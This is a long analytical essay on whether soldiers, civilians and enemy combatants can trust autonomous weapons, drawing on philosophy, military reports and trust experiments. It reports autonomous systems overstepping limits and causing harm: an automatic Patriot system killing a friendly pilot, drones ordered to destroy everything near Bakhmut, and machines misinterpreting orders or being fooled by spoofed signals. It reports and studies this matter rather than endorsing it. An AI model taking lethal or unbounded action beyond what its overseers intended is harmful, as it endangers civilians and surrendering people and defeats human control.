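Whether adaptation makes a weapon unpredictable depends on what one is trying to predict. An ordinary artillery shell can't correct its course after it leaves the barrel, and the wind may carry it wide. A guided shell adjusts its fins throughout the flight. Nobody can predict the exact adjustments, but they usually bring the shell closer to the target, so its crew can predict where it will land better than they could with an ordinary shell.

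Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct autonomous machines somewhat as they direct people under mission command. A machine would choose its own means within bounds set by the commander's intent, which is a statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired result. They think a commander can have confidence in such a machine, but that the trust can't be mutual because the machine doesn't trust anyone. They also warn that the machine is more likely to misinterpret its orders and exceed its bounds in complex surroundings.

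How far this helps depends on how the weapon recognises its limits. Some limits, such as a ban on attacking outside a certain valley or after six o'clock, require only a position fix or a clock. A simple device can enforce these, and engineers can test it like any other equipment, although an enemy could still mislead it about its position by faking the satellite signal. Other limits require the same judgement that made the weapon hard to predict.

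Danks gives Increment the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order doesn't know how the robot will move through the room, which may not matter, or whom it will consider hostile, which matters enormously. An order to attack only hostile people sets no reliable limit if the robot decides who is hostile. Danks also thinks today's systems can be very reliable in particular contexts but are not necessarily good at noticing that the context has changed. An enemy has good reason to change it, as pranksters do when they put tape on a stop sign and a self-driving car mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

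So thin trust in an adaptive weapon makes sense where simple limits exclude everything it would be wrong to hit. Open sea again comes closer to meeting this condition than the road past the outpost, where any boundary that includes the mine-layers also includes the farmers. "More autonomy, less trust" is therefore too broad as a rule, but it holds for a weapon whose added autonomy lets it determine who counts as an enemy in a place where civilians live.

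### Three remedies

Roff and Danks suggest three changes rather than concluding that armies must do without autonomous weapons, and they think armies may need all three. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, much as soldiers already do with military animals. The whole unit could train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone understands the weapon and its uses.

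When a weapon has a handler, soldiers who don't understand the weapon can instead trust her to judge when it is safe to launch, because they can know her reasons. Training together gives the whole unit more experience of what the weapon does, and so extends thin trust to more conditions. Galliott and Wyatt also recommend such training, especially for officers, because soldiers are unlikely to trust a machine that their own lieutenant doesn't want beside her, and may leave it behind.

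Neither remedy helps much if the weapon doesn't explain its behavior to its users, so the buying process matters. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of a soldier driving in a convoy of partly unmanned trucks who needs to know what the other trucks will do if they meet an obstacle. The system can tell him in language he understands only if somebody wrote that ability into the original requirements, long before he saw the truck.

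British rules have moved in this direction. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card from a project with the British defence laboratory Dstl, summarises Roff and Danks's argument and links it to a defence ministry directive of November 2024. The directive requires qualified staff, continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lives, and designs transparent enough for operators to understand and predict the systems' behaviour.

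### Weapons as military dogs

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses the idea of a handler to argue that trust does not require transparency. Dogs are opaque too, and they sometimes disobey, but armies have long taken them to war. A handler has worked with her dog for so long that she can sense when it is likely to misbehave, and she doesn't need a theory of how dogs think. Wood observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Similarly, tank commanders can sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what.

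Wood wants handlers to be present from the training stage, where they would study the data the system learns from and the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. Wood compares two Labradors that have learned to fetch. The one trained for hunting charges over obstacles, while the one trained as a guide dog puts its owner's safety first. Someone present during the training would know which behaviour to expect.

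In the field, officers would give orders to the handler, who would decide whether it was lawful to use the system there and would have to halt the strike if it wasn't. Afterwards the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and would have some say in any retraining. The handler would be responsible for the system's mistakes, as a combat dog's handler is responsible for what the dog does once the muzzle is off.

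Familiarity looks more like a way of learning what a thing will do, through practice instead of written test results, than a separate ground for trust. If it were a separate ground, Roff and Danks would be wrong to think that soldiers must know either what a thing will do or why. If it is a way of learning, Wood's handler has thin trust, though it is richer and covers a wider range of conditions. Whether that trust justifies handing over a lethal decision then depends on how well people familiar with a thing can predict what it will do.

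The evidence on that is mixed. Wood admits in a footnote that owners familiar with their pets don't always predict their behaviour well, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. So the owner may trust the dog more than the psychologist does without having better grounds. Familiarity can also make people less watchful. Konaev and colleagues cite several studies in which even skilled pilots and air traffic controllers, used to highly reliable automation, were worse at noticing malfunctions when the automation was in control than when they were. In one simulator study of 25 pilots, those with more experience were less likely to detect failures.

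In Iraq in April 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system mistook a US Navy fighter for a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the crews to ready their launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired seconds later and killed the pilot. Investigators partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in automation. The operators' training had encouraged that trust and had given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles.

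Wood could reply that those operators were not handlers in the proposed sense, because nobody had taught them to look for ways to fool the system. That is fair, but it makes the proposal depend on demanding training that an army in a hurry may cut short. A dog handler also usually finds out within moments that she misjudged the dog, whereas the operator of a loitering munition may never learn whether the man by the road was a farmer, and so may have no chance to correct a mistaken gut feeling.

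### Where the comparison breaks down

Wood concedes that machines differ from dogs in several ways. A network can spread one fault across many weapons, so a mistake can do far more damage than a single dog could. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, but a machine may fail because of a programming error, electronic interference or training data that an enemy has tampered with, so its handler has to watch for different warning signs. A machine's mistake may also point to a flaw throughout the system, while a dog's often stems from the particular situation.

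Affection for robots can also lead soldiers to take the risks that the robots were meant to spare them. Wood retells reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who, in tears, brought in a broken robot and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program, which technicians can load into a new body, so that she can sacrifice the old one without losing her partner. It is unclear how a machine could show sincerity, which some researchers count as part of moral trust, although Wood thinks dogs can show it.

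Wood still wants handlers to view their machines as collaborators, whether or not the machines are agents. Wood thinks people who see an AI system as a tool like a hammer will forget that it can surprise them. That may be true, but people also relax around dogs, and Wood acknowledges the worry that comparing machines to such familiar animals could reduce scrutiny or encourage unwarranted trust. Nobody has yet studied which effect is stronger.

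A critic could add that a software update can change an autonomous system's behavior overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog. The new version may be better on average and still fail in situations the old one handled safely, and the handler learned to recognize problems by working with the old one. Wood's suggestion of pairing her with the program makes this worse, since the program is the part that changes. Konaev and colleagues point out that some advanced systems keep learning after they enter service, so a handler's knowledge can go out of date even without an update.

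An army could delay each new version of the software until handlers had retrained with it, but the enemy would then have longer to learn how to fool the old one. A compromise might be to let handlers test each update and then accept or refuse it. This goes a little further than Wood, who would give handlers a say in retraining.

Distance also matters, because a dog usually works close enough for its handler to see its ears go back and call it off. A munition that has lost its radio link gives no such signs and can't receive a command, so the handler's skill is useful only until launch. In the Increment interview, Danks likewise emphasizes a human decision before the mission starts, because nobody may be able to recall the weapon afterwards.

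Machines have one advantage over dogs, which is that a thousand munitions can run the same program. What a handler learns from one munition therefore applies to the rest, as long as their sensors and bodies are alike, whereas every dog is different. This matters for weapons that destroy themselves in their first successful attack, because no handler could get to know one of them over a career.

These differences also affect responsibility. Wood's proposal settles who must answer for a wrongful death, but it doesn't enable that person to foresee the death. If a handler launches a weapon in conditions where she has seen it fail, it is fair to blame her. If the weapon fails because of an update nobody told her about, much of the blame belongs to whoever issued the update.

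### Trustworthy for whom, and against whom?

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of American, British and Australian defence documents, argues that focusing on whether soldiers can trust their own side's weapons pushes political questions aside. Officials discuss how to make weapons trustworthy and ethical instead of asking whom they will use them against and for what purpose.

The study finds that the documents often take the trustworthiness of future weapons for granted. Australia's navy says it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". A British strategy describes the immediate challenge as ensuring that ethical issues and questions of trust do not impede the responsible development of AI, as if trust were mainly an obstacle to adoption. The documents also tend to contrast their own side's scruples with an enemy's lack of them. Kate Devitt, a former chief scientist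 of a government-funded Australian research centre, said in an interview that Australia should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie".

The study doesn't show that this language has changed any military decision, and leaves that question to future research. Its criticism also applies to trust between people, since soldiers who trusted one another completely have burned villages together. But the study does identify a gap in thin trust, thick trust and familiarity, because an army could have all three in its weapons and still be fighting an unjust war.

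Wood comes closest to addressing this by remarking that peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy that an army at war would trust, because their missions differ. But in both cases the mission is that of the drone's owners. The Australian cadets' concern was similarly limited. Between 83 and 89 per cent rated reducing harm to their own forces, to allies and to civilians as an important benefit of autonomous systems, but fewer than 12 per cent said the same of reducing harm to enemy combatants.

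## Whether civilians and enemy soldiers can trust a machine

Handlers and joint training may help soldiers trust their own side's weapons, but they do nothing to help civilians or enemy soldiers trust them. Neither group has seen the weapons' test results, and both have reason to be wary of the people who sent them. Their trust can still matter to an army, because some wars are hard to win without help from civilians, and in any war fewer people die on both sides if enemy soldiers dare to surrender.

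### Robots in a counter-insurgency

In 2011 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that an army consisting mostly of autonomous robots could not win a counter-insurgency, a war against fighters who hide among civilians. Suppose such an army asks a farmer who has been laying mines on his road. If he answers, the insurgents may attack him at night, so he has to trust the army to treat him decently, be able to protect him, and still be there next year.

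Like Baier, Simpson has in mind a fuller kind of trust than reliance, in which the farmer expects a soldier to take him into account. She might deserve this trust because honouring it is in her interest, or because she is fond of him. But Simpson thinks the most important and wide-ranging trust rests on good character, which involves at least valuing certain things steadily and having the sense to act on them. The farmer can't list in advance everything he will need from the soldiers, and if they have good character he doesn't have to. Simpson argues that a robot only follows rules, and that sooner or later the rules will make it do something perverse that would count as a failure of judgement in a person.

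Simpson thinks that building a robot that acts from good character would defeat the purpose of using robots, which is to avoid sending people to die. Once a robot could act from good motives, people would begin to care about it and hold it responsible, and sending it to be destroyed would no longer have a moral advantage over sending a person.

Simpson also thinks that sending robots gives civilians less reason to believe a government will see a war through, because a government that risks only machines loses little by staying and can leave whenever it likes. He welcomes this, because the losses war brings help to keep it a last resort. But he doesn't think killing by robots is always wrong, and *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2016) defends its moral permissibility.

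### What could replace good character

In a 2019 reply to Simpson, C. Lord doubts that civilians often trust soldiers for their character. To know that a soldier is good, a farmer would have to see her act in many situations and know why she acted. But she is under orders, her comrades are watching, and her superiors can punish her. If she pays him for a chicken, he can't tell whether she is honest or afraid of punishment. Simpson has suggested elsewhere that people can rely on institutions to vouch for their members, or assume that strangers are decent when little is at stake. Lord answers that the farmer would first need grounds for trusting the institution, and that his life is at stake.

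Foreign soldiers may also have different values from the villagers. Lord adds that if good character requires only some stable values and the competence to act sensibly on them, engineers can arguably already program a robot to have it. If it requires sharing the villagers' values, many foreign soldiers lack it too. This is a good reply to anyone who demands deep agreement, but Simpson thinks people agree fairly widely about the value of some things. A foreign soldier and an Afghan farmer may disagree about a great deal and still both think it terrible to shoot a child, and the farmer may need that agreement most.

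Lord proposes less demanding grounds for trust. The farmer could trust soldiers because misconduct would get them punished. He could also trust them to do a job they have taken on, as a car owner trusts a regular mechanic without knowing much about his motives. This trust is more than prediction, because the owner will feel betrayed if the mechanic does the work badly. Lord thinks villagers might come to trust robots in a similar role, and points out that people easily treat machines as social beings. Some owners grow attached to their robot vacuum cleaners, and users confided in ELIZA, an early chatbot that did little more than rephrase what they had said.

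Most of this supports relying on the robot and trusting the people responsible for it. The mechanic knows that the customer depends on him, and he has accepted the job and can lose the customer. Present robots have accepted nothing and have nothing to lose. But their commander can go to prison and their government has a reputation to protect, so the farmer may have grounds for trusting the commander and the government not to send a machine that will shoot him. Lord concedes that people may treat limited robots only as tools, but expects something closer to trust if robots become more advanced. The vacuum cleaners and ELIZA show that people can trust a machine without good grounds, so such trust is a poor reason to ask a farmer to risk his life.

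The farmer only needs to rely on a robot to walk past it at a checkpoint, but to inform on his neighbours he also needs someone to promise that the robot will stay, and he has to believe the promise. Lord deliberately leaves out armies whose human members could win this trust themselves. A real army could put a few officers in the village and use robots for the patrols, and Simpson's argument is much weaker against that arrangement.

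In spring 2026, a military robot approached Antonina Horuzha, a 77-year-old woman who was struggling to get out of the Ukrainian town of Lyman (Wilkins, 2026, *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*). Its operators had attached a piece of blanket with the words "grandma, sit down", and she rode away on the robot. From the note, she could tell that people had sent the machine and meant to help. But she had expected to die among the trees, so she might have accepted almost any offer of a ride.

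Lord also disputes what a robot force would signal to villagers. If no soldiers are dying, voters at home may put less pressure on the government to withdraw, so using robots could suggest that it plans to stay. If robots protected villagers better than soldiers do, leaving the robots at home might look like neglect. How villagers interpret a robot force probably depends on what else they know about the government that sent it. Neither Simpson nor Lord offers evidence from villages, and Lord grants only for the sake of argument that winning over civilians helps win such wars.

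Simpson's claim that sending a trustworthy robot instead of a soldier would have no moral benefit also has a gap, because a robot might respond to moral reasons without being able to suffer. In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Zac Cogley argues that engineers could one day build military robots that respond to moral considerations and to blame but feel no pain. Soldiers might still grieve for such a robot, as some already do for bomb-disposal machines. But its destruction could be less bad than a soldier's death, which would be a reason to send the robot instead.

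### Fighting a machine as an opponent

An enemy soldier has to understand a weapon to fight it. In *The Combatant's Stance*, Ohlin (2016) argues that if the weapon is sophisticated enough, she will have to treat it much as she treats a human opponent. He builds on Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Suppose three armoured vehicles pull back behind a ridge. A soldier who asks what they are trying to achieve may suspect an ambush instead of assuming a retreat and chasing them. She assumes that they are enemies, would destroy her if they could, and are moving to avoid being hit. These assumptions are useful whether people or computers control the vehicles.

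Alan Turing proposed that if a computer could pass for a human in a written conversation, we should accept that it thinks. Ohlin adapts this into a "Turing Test for Combatancy", which a weapon passes if, from a distance, it functions just like any other combatant, attacking targets, protecting its own side and trying to obey the laws of war. A soldier facing it can destroy it, avoid it, or surrender and hope that it spares her. If it holds its fire whenever an ambulance passes, she may be able to make sense of this only by viewing it as committed to those laws.

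This does not imply that the weapon is conscious, has rights or deserves punishment, and Ohlin leaves those questions open. He compares the weapon to an army of children too young to be fully responsible for what they did. The laws of war would still apply to the fighting.

Ohlin goes too far, though, in saying that soldiers would have no other practical way to deal with such a weapon because they can't see inside it. Armies capture and dismantle each other's weapons. A soldier who knows the target list that specialists found in the Russian drones may predict such a drone better than one who asks what a rational enemy would want. She would probably do best to use the weapon's apparent aims to guess where it will go and its design to guess what it will mistake for a target.

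The combatant's stance is also a poor guide to whether the weapon will show restraint. A machine that manoeuvres like a good platoon may not react as one would when a soldier raises his hands to surrender, much as Danks's polite self-driving car might not slow down for a ball. An enemy soldier would learn little about this from watching the machine fight unless she had also seen someone surrender to it.

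### Resenting a machine

People who have to think of a weapon as having aims may also start to blame it for those aims. Ohlin argues this in a 2021 chapter, *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes*, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Oxford University Press). Drawing on Strawson's work on resentment and gratitude, he says that people may find it impossible to view such weapons with complete detachment, even though the weapons are deterministic, and that enemy fighters and civilians may respond to them as if they were free agents.

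Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that these weapons would kill fewer civilians in a counter-insurgency. Ohlin replies that even a detached and objective decision by a machine may not make the local population any less resentful, and that some resentment of lethal force is inevitable. He concludes that armies can't count on autonomous weapons to reduce that resentment.

This is a prediction, and the number of deaths must matter too. If a weapon kills ten fewer farmers, ten fewer families are in mourning. Ohlin's point is more persuasive about how a family reacts to a death that does occur. The dead man's brothers can't take revenge on a loitering munition that blew itself up, so they may attack the nearest soldiers instead. For those soldiers it makes little difference whether the brothers blame the machine or the army. (Some may also feel that killing by machine is disrespectful,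 a claim that Robert Sparrow examines in *Robots and respect*.)

Ohlin's view is also a problem for Simpson's. People who resent a robot feel that it owed them some consideration, and Simpson's fuller kind of trust involves expecting that consideration. If villagers can resent robots, perhaps they can also trust them, although trust could take years to develop and a single death might be enough to cause resentment.

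The robot may not deserve the resentment, and for now the people who sent it are more suitable targets. In his earlier article, Ohlin argues that courts could convict a commander of committing a war crime through a weapon, whether or not the weapon was itself a responsible agent, just as they have convicted leaders of committing crimes through organisations. But he expects that commanders will more often launch a weapon despite knowing there is a strong chance of an unlawful attack. International criminal law is unclear about whether such recklessness is enough for a conviction, so the brothers may know who launched the weapon but never see that person punished.

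### Surrendering to a machine

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that it had attacked Russian positions in Kharkiv region with flying drones and exploding ground robots. It said that when another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians inside surrendered to avoid being blown up (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, 2025). In January 2026 three more Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed ground robot near Lyman. They approached it one at a time, took off their gear and lay down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) calls the robot autonomous, but the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes it as remotely piloted. One company that makes such robots told Business Insider that it hadn't expected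 Russians to surrender to them (Charter 97, *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own*, 2026).

A soldier in a dugout sees a robot with a machine gun outside. To surrender, he has to think there is some chance that whoever or whatever controls the gun will notice him, recognize that he is surrendering, and hold fire until someone takes him prisoner, even if he stumbles or reaches for a bandage. If he gives himself one chance in twenty of surviving in the dugout, coming out can make sense even if he thinks the robot will probably shoot him.

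A desperate soldier's surrender to a robot is weak evidence of how much he trusts it. In autumn 2026 Ukraine said that it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that used armed robots, some dropped more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that some of the prisoners described eating bark and grass. CNN could not verify the Ukrainian account.

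If the robot has an operator, the soldier's beliefs are mostly about her. He can assume that she knows what raised hands mean and may have her own reasons for sparing him. Ukraine's defence minister wrote in March 2026 that each captive "is an opportunity to bring our defenders home", according to Charter 97 (2026). A Russian soldier who knows that the two sides exchange prisoners can count on Ukraine's interest in taking captives without thinking well of the operator. Such an interest is one of Lord's substitutes for good character, and it works between enemies. Trust based on a role also works between enemies, because the law of war gives a captor duties towards a prisoner she may hate.

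The Ukrainian operators also make their intentions clear. In the incident that Charter 97 describes, they used a drone's loudspeaker to tell Russian paratroopers to raise their hands and follow it, and four did. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* describes a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live", which lets Russian soldiers arrange by text message to meet a drone and follow it away from the front. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* reports that in several cases operators kept surrendering soldiers in view until ground troops could take them into custody.

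If the robot has no operator, the soldier has to believe that someone designed it to recognise surrender, that it can recognise his gesture, and that it will stop when it does. He doesn't need to think it merciful, so process-based trust would be enough. But he has no test record to base that trust on, and from the dugout he probably can't tell whether anyone is operating the robot.

Some autonomous weapons would give an enemy soldier no chance to surrender. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian team instructed ten drones to destroy everything they encountered near Bakhmut, probably in the test that Toggweiler described. It is hard to see how the two Russians who died could have surrendered to drones with those instructions.

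The First Additional Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Critics of autonomous weapons say that machines can't recognise the subtle cues involved, according to *Bombs, Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which itself favours these weapons. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains why the task is difficult. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He also intends to make this so clear to the enemy that missing it would be unreasonable. The signals vary with the setting. A tank crew may turn the turret backwards and climb out on top, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag.

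Machine vision has improved a great deal since Sparrow wrote, so deception is probably now a harder problem than spotting raised hands. If a weapon always spares people who raise their hands, enemy soldiers can raise them whenever it appears and pick up their rifles when it leaves. If it is trained to treat some raised hands as a trick, it may kill people who are really surrendering. Human soldiers face the same problem, but they can shout an order, watch how the person responds and take away any weapons.

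Sparrow points out that if soldiers surrender to a machine that can't take prisoners, and no troops are nearby, they might be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their enemies could then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick. The Ukrainian practice of escorting men to human captors avoids this problem, but works only if the captors are within walking distance.

Sparrow also considers a surrender beacon, a device that would send an agreed radio signal to any autonomous weapon in range. It would suit ships and tanks, but many infantry units and most insurgents wouldn't have one. If armies stopped recognising other signals, a soldier who had lost his beacon couldn't surrender to a machine. "I Want to Live" serves a similar purpose by telephone. The soldier tells a human that he intends to surrender before he meets the drone, but he needs a working phone and a commander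 who doesn't read his messages.

A weapon also needs to recognise more for itself the longer it operates alone. Someone who fires a torpedo at a ship can first check that the ship hasn't surrendered. If the ship surrenders after the torpedo is fired, Sparrow regards the sinking as a tragedy and not a war crime. But a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for hours may find people whom no human has checked for signs of surrender. Sparrow suggests that using such a weapon when it can't recognise surrender might break the ban on ordering that there be no survivors. Whether it does depends on whether the ban requires armies to keep surrender possible or only forbids them from deliberately ruling it out.

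An army that uses both kinds of robot also has a practical reason to care about this. If Russian soldiers hear that some Ukrainian robots fire on men with their hands up, they will have less reason to surrender to the robots whose operators would spare them.

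## What experiments show about why people trust

Most participants in research on trust in machines are in no danger at the time. They answer questions online, in a laboratory or at a staff college, and seldom have to act on their answers. Their answers fit the common view of trust fairly well. People readily imagine reasons for what another human did, and often excuse the human because of them. When they explain why they would trust a machine, they mostly talk about how accurate it is, what happens if it fails, and whether a human is in charge of it. But none of the best-known experiments tests the common view directly, which would require people to hand over a lethal decision while researchers varied the decider's reasons and its track record separately.

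Researchers who study trust also measure several different things. Suppose a commander could leave the road to either the soldier at the outpost or the loitering munition. Researchers could ask him which he would rather use, how far he trusts each on a scale from one to seven, and how much blame each would deserve for killing the farmer. They could also measure reliance by seeing whether he acts on a warning from one of them that contradicts what he sees himself. These measures needn't agree. He might trust the soldier more and still send the munition because he doesn't want to lose her. He might also blame her more for a mistake because he thinks she could have known better. So we can learn little about the ground of his trust from a preference or a blame rating until we know his reasons for it.

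### Performance trust and moral trust

In a 2021 chapter on trust between humans and robots, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman divide trust into four scales: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. People rate a human or a robot from 0 to 7 on sixteen words or phrases, four for each scale. The reliable scale includes "predictable" and "consistent", the capable scale "skilled", the sincere scale "candid" and the ethical scale "principled". Respondents can also answer that a word does not fit, so someone who thinks a robot can't be sincere doesn't have to give it the low mark that a liar would get.

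Malle and Ullman's reliable and capable scales measure performance trust, which they first called capacity trust, and their sincere and ethical scales measure moral trust. In a 2023 revision, they replaced the sincere scale with two others, transparency and benevolence, but kept the division between performance and moral trust.

The scales for performance trust and moral trust measure what people think an agent is like, not why they think so, so neither rating shows whether the trust is process-based or reasons-based. The commander might rate the soldier as highly reliable because he knows she cares about not shooting farmers. He might rate a munition as ethical because it spared every civilian in two hundred trials. To find out why he trusts them, researchers would have to ask him why he gave those ratings, or give him new evidence and see which ratings change.

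### Blame for a missile strike

Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz have studied how people judge a machine that decides whether to kill. "AI in the Sky", which they published with Stuti Thapa Magar in 2019, reports three surveys about a military dilemma, whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Some participants read that a human drone pilot made the decision, and others that an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone did.

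Of the participants, 72 per cent were comfortable judging the AI morally and 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norms to the machines and the pilot, and more than 80 per cent said that the decider should launch. The comparison leaves out the people most convinced that moral judgement doesn't apply to machines, who were nearly half the sample for the drone.

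However, people blamed humans and machines differently. They tended to be more lenient toward a pilot who launched the strike, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that supported it. They were less ready to see a machine as part of one, so they didn't give it the same excuse. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) review this research and conclude that justifications best explain the difference. People find a justification for the human's decision by imagining what it was like to make, but they can't do this for a machine. Malle and Scheutz therefore think that such machines will have to state their justifications if people are to accept their decisions.

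Blame comes after the event and trust before it. A commander may understand perfectly why a pilot launched, forgive him, and still not want him on the next mission. The blame ratings are therefore weak evidence about trust. The explanation for them is more useful, because it suggests that people bring reasons into their judgement of a human without being told any. The pilot in the story never explained himself. (Whether people understand other people's decisions as well as they think they do is a separate question.)

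Later work supports the difference in blame better than the proposed explanation for it. In 2025 Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published thirteen studies with 7,670 participants, using versions of the trolley problem, in which several people will die unless the decider sacrifices one. Participants again held humans and robots to broadly similar norms. They blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice the one person, but showed no consistent difference in blame for going ahead. The researchers suspected that people sympathised with a human who faced an impossible choice, but found only mixed evidence for this.

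### Reasons, causes and minds

If people trusted machines only as mechanisms, one might expect them to explain what machines do only by causes. In a 2019 study, Maartje de Graaf and Malle tested how people explain robot behaviour. They separated reasons from mere causes, much as Anscombe did, and counted a third kind of explanation that gives the background to someone's reasons, as in "she waited because she is a patient person".

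De Graaf and Malle asked participants to explain actions that people found about equally intentional and surprising whether a human or a robot performed them. Participants used the same kinds of explanation for both, though they used some more often for one than for the other. They explained the robot's actions by what it wanted or believed as well as by what caused it to move.

So when people explain behaviour, they attribute reasons, not just causes, to machines as well as humans. That doesn't mean they trust robots because of those reasons. A driver may say that the car "thinks" the road is clear without having a view about what the car values. These participants only explained actions they had read about, and didn't have to depend on the robot for anything.

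In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They were averse even when the outcome was good. People who thought machines could not fully think or feel tended to be more averse, and this perception statistically accounted for part of the aversion.

That last finding counts against the idea that people care only about results. But it concerns a single good outcome, and a person who objects to a machine that happened to save one patient might accept one that had saved ten thousand. Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to advice and by making it seem more able to feel or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but none easily eliminated the aversion. People seemed to want both competence and a mind, and the studies don't show how much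 of one would make up for a lack of the other.

Both papers came out before millions of people had talked to language models, which can at least sound as though they think. More recent studies of AI advice only partly support Bigman and Gray's findings. People are still reluctant to let an AI act for them, but its moral arguments can persuade them.

### What the public says about AI systems

For *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) surveyed more than 450 people from over thirty countries in November and December 2023. Participants read short descriptions of eight pairs of imaginary AI products and said which product in each pair they would trust more and which they thought would give better results. Most products were civilian, such as a restaurant recommender or a driverless bus, but one pair was surveillance drones, one watching enemy seas and the other watching land.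 Inie sorted about 3,000 written answers into four rationales, or lines of reasoning about what makes a system trustworthy.

She calls the first "human favoritism". People who reason this way think a machine can't do as well as a human, so they trust it more if any human directs it or checks its output. Some preferred the driverless bus to a driverless lorry because they assumed the bus would have a driver.

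According to the "black box" rationale, people should trust only what they can question and explain, so the human who checks the system has to be an expert. One respondent trusted a research tool for lawyers more than a similar tool for jurors because a lawyer, unlike a juror, could spot its mistakes.

Inie uses the name "OPSEC", from the military term for operations security, for people who are wary of anything that uses AI. They worry about privacy, hidden motives and what happens if the system fails, and they tend to trust a system only when little is at stake. When a description avoided words such as "AI" and "neural network", some of them took the product to be something other than AI and trusted it more, though the technology was the same.

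The fourth rationale, "wicked world, tame computers", is that many problems are too messy for an algorithm. People who reason this way trust machines with tasks they consider simple, but they disagree about which tasks are simple. One respondent trusted the maritime drone more because objects are easier to tell apart at sea, while another trusted it less because she couldn't imagine how a drone would work above the sea.

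These answers address the question more directly than ratings do, and they are mostly about process: what the machine can do, who checks it and how badly it might fail. Hardly anyone used ethical terms. Words beginning with "ethic" appeared three times in more than 3,000 answers, and "fair" was equally rare. When people worried about motives, they usually meant those of the company or government behind the system, such as whether someone had designed an investment adviser to experiment on its customers.

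Inie deliberately gives no figures for how many people used each rationale, so her survey doesn't show which was most common. Her respondents also chose only between two drones, and they might have talked about values far more if one of the options had been a human sentry.

### Troops who call in aircraft

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked soldiers to make a similar choice. From 2014 to early 2015, they surveyed about 450 American joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help to find targets. They asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations. Almost 90 per cent preferred the crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high.

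In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for one. They argue that troops preferred manned aircraft because they wanted a pilot with "skin in the game". Some interviewees imagined drone pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" whose distance from the battle had cut their emotional tie to the troops.

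These drones were Predators and Reapers, so both kinds of aircraft had human pilots. The survey therefore compared a pilot overhead with one perhaps thousands of kilometres away, rather than a human with a machine. If Macdonald and Schneider are right about the cause, the troops preferred a pilot who had a personal stake in getting it right, which is evidence of reasons-based trust between people. But Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that there was no evidence that such pilots performed better.

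The military writers Jon Askonas and Colby Howard quickly disputed the finding in War on the Rocks, objecting that none of the soldiers Macdonald and Schneider quoted had referred to actual experience with drones. Macdonald and Schneider replied with more of their data. On average, only 20 per cent of the strikes respondents had controlled involved drones. Those with more drone experience than average were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Support for drones doubled among those who had more contact than average with the remote pilots, but this was not statistically significant either.

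Anderson, Blair and seven colleagues (2018) criticized Macdonald and Schneider's study at greater length in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. Several of the nine had flown Predators or Reapers. They pointed out that fires observers aren't certified to control air strikes, and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, who may well prefer crewed aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider had also recruited some respondents through others, which can produce a sample of friends who think alike.

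Anderson and colleagues argue that controllers choose an aircraft for what it can do. A fighter's smallest bombs may be too big to drop 30 metres from friendly troops, whereas a Reaper can circle for hours and fire a small missile. They report that in the battle against Islamic State at Sirte in Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were so close to friendly forces that a ground commander had to accept the risk explicitly, and some were within 25 metres. They argue that troops who distrusted drones would be unlikely to have asked for strikes this close.

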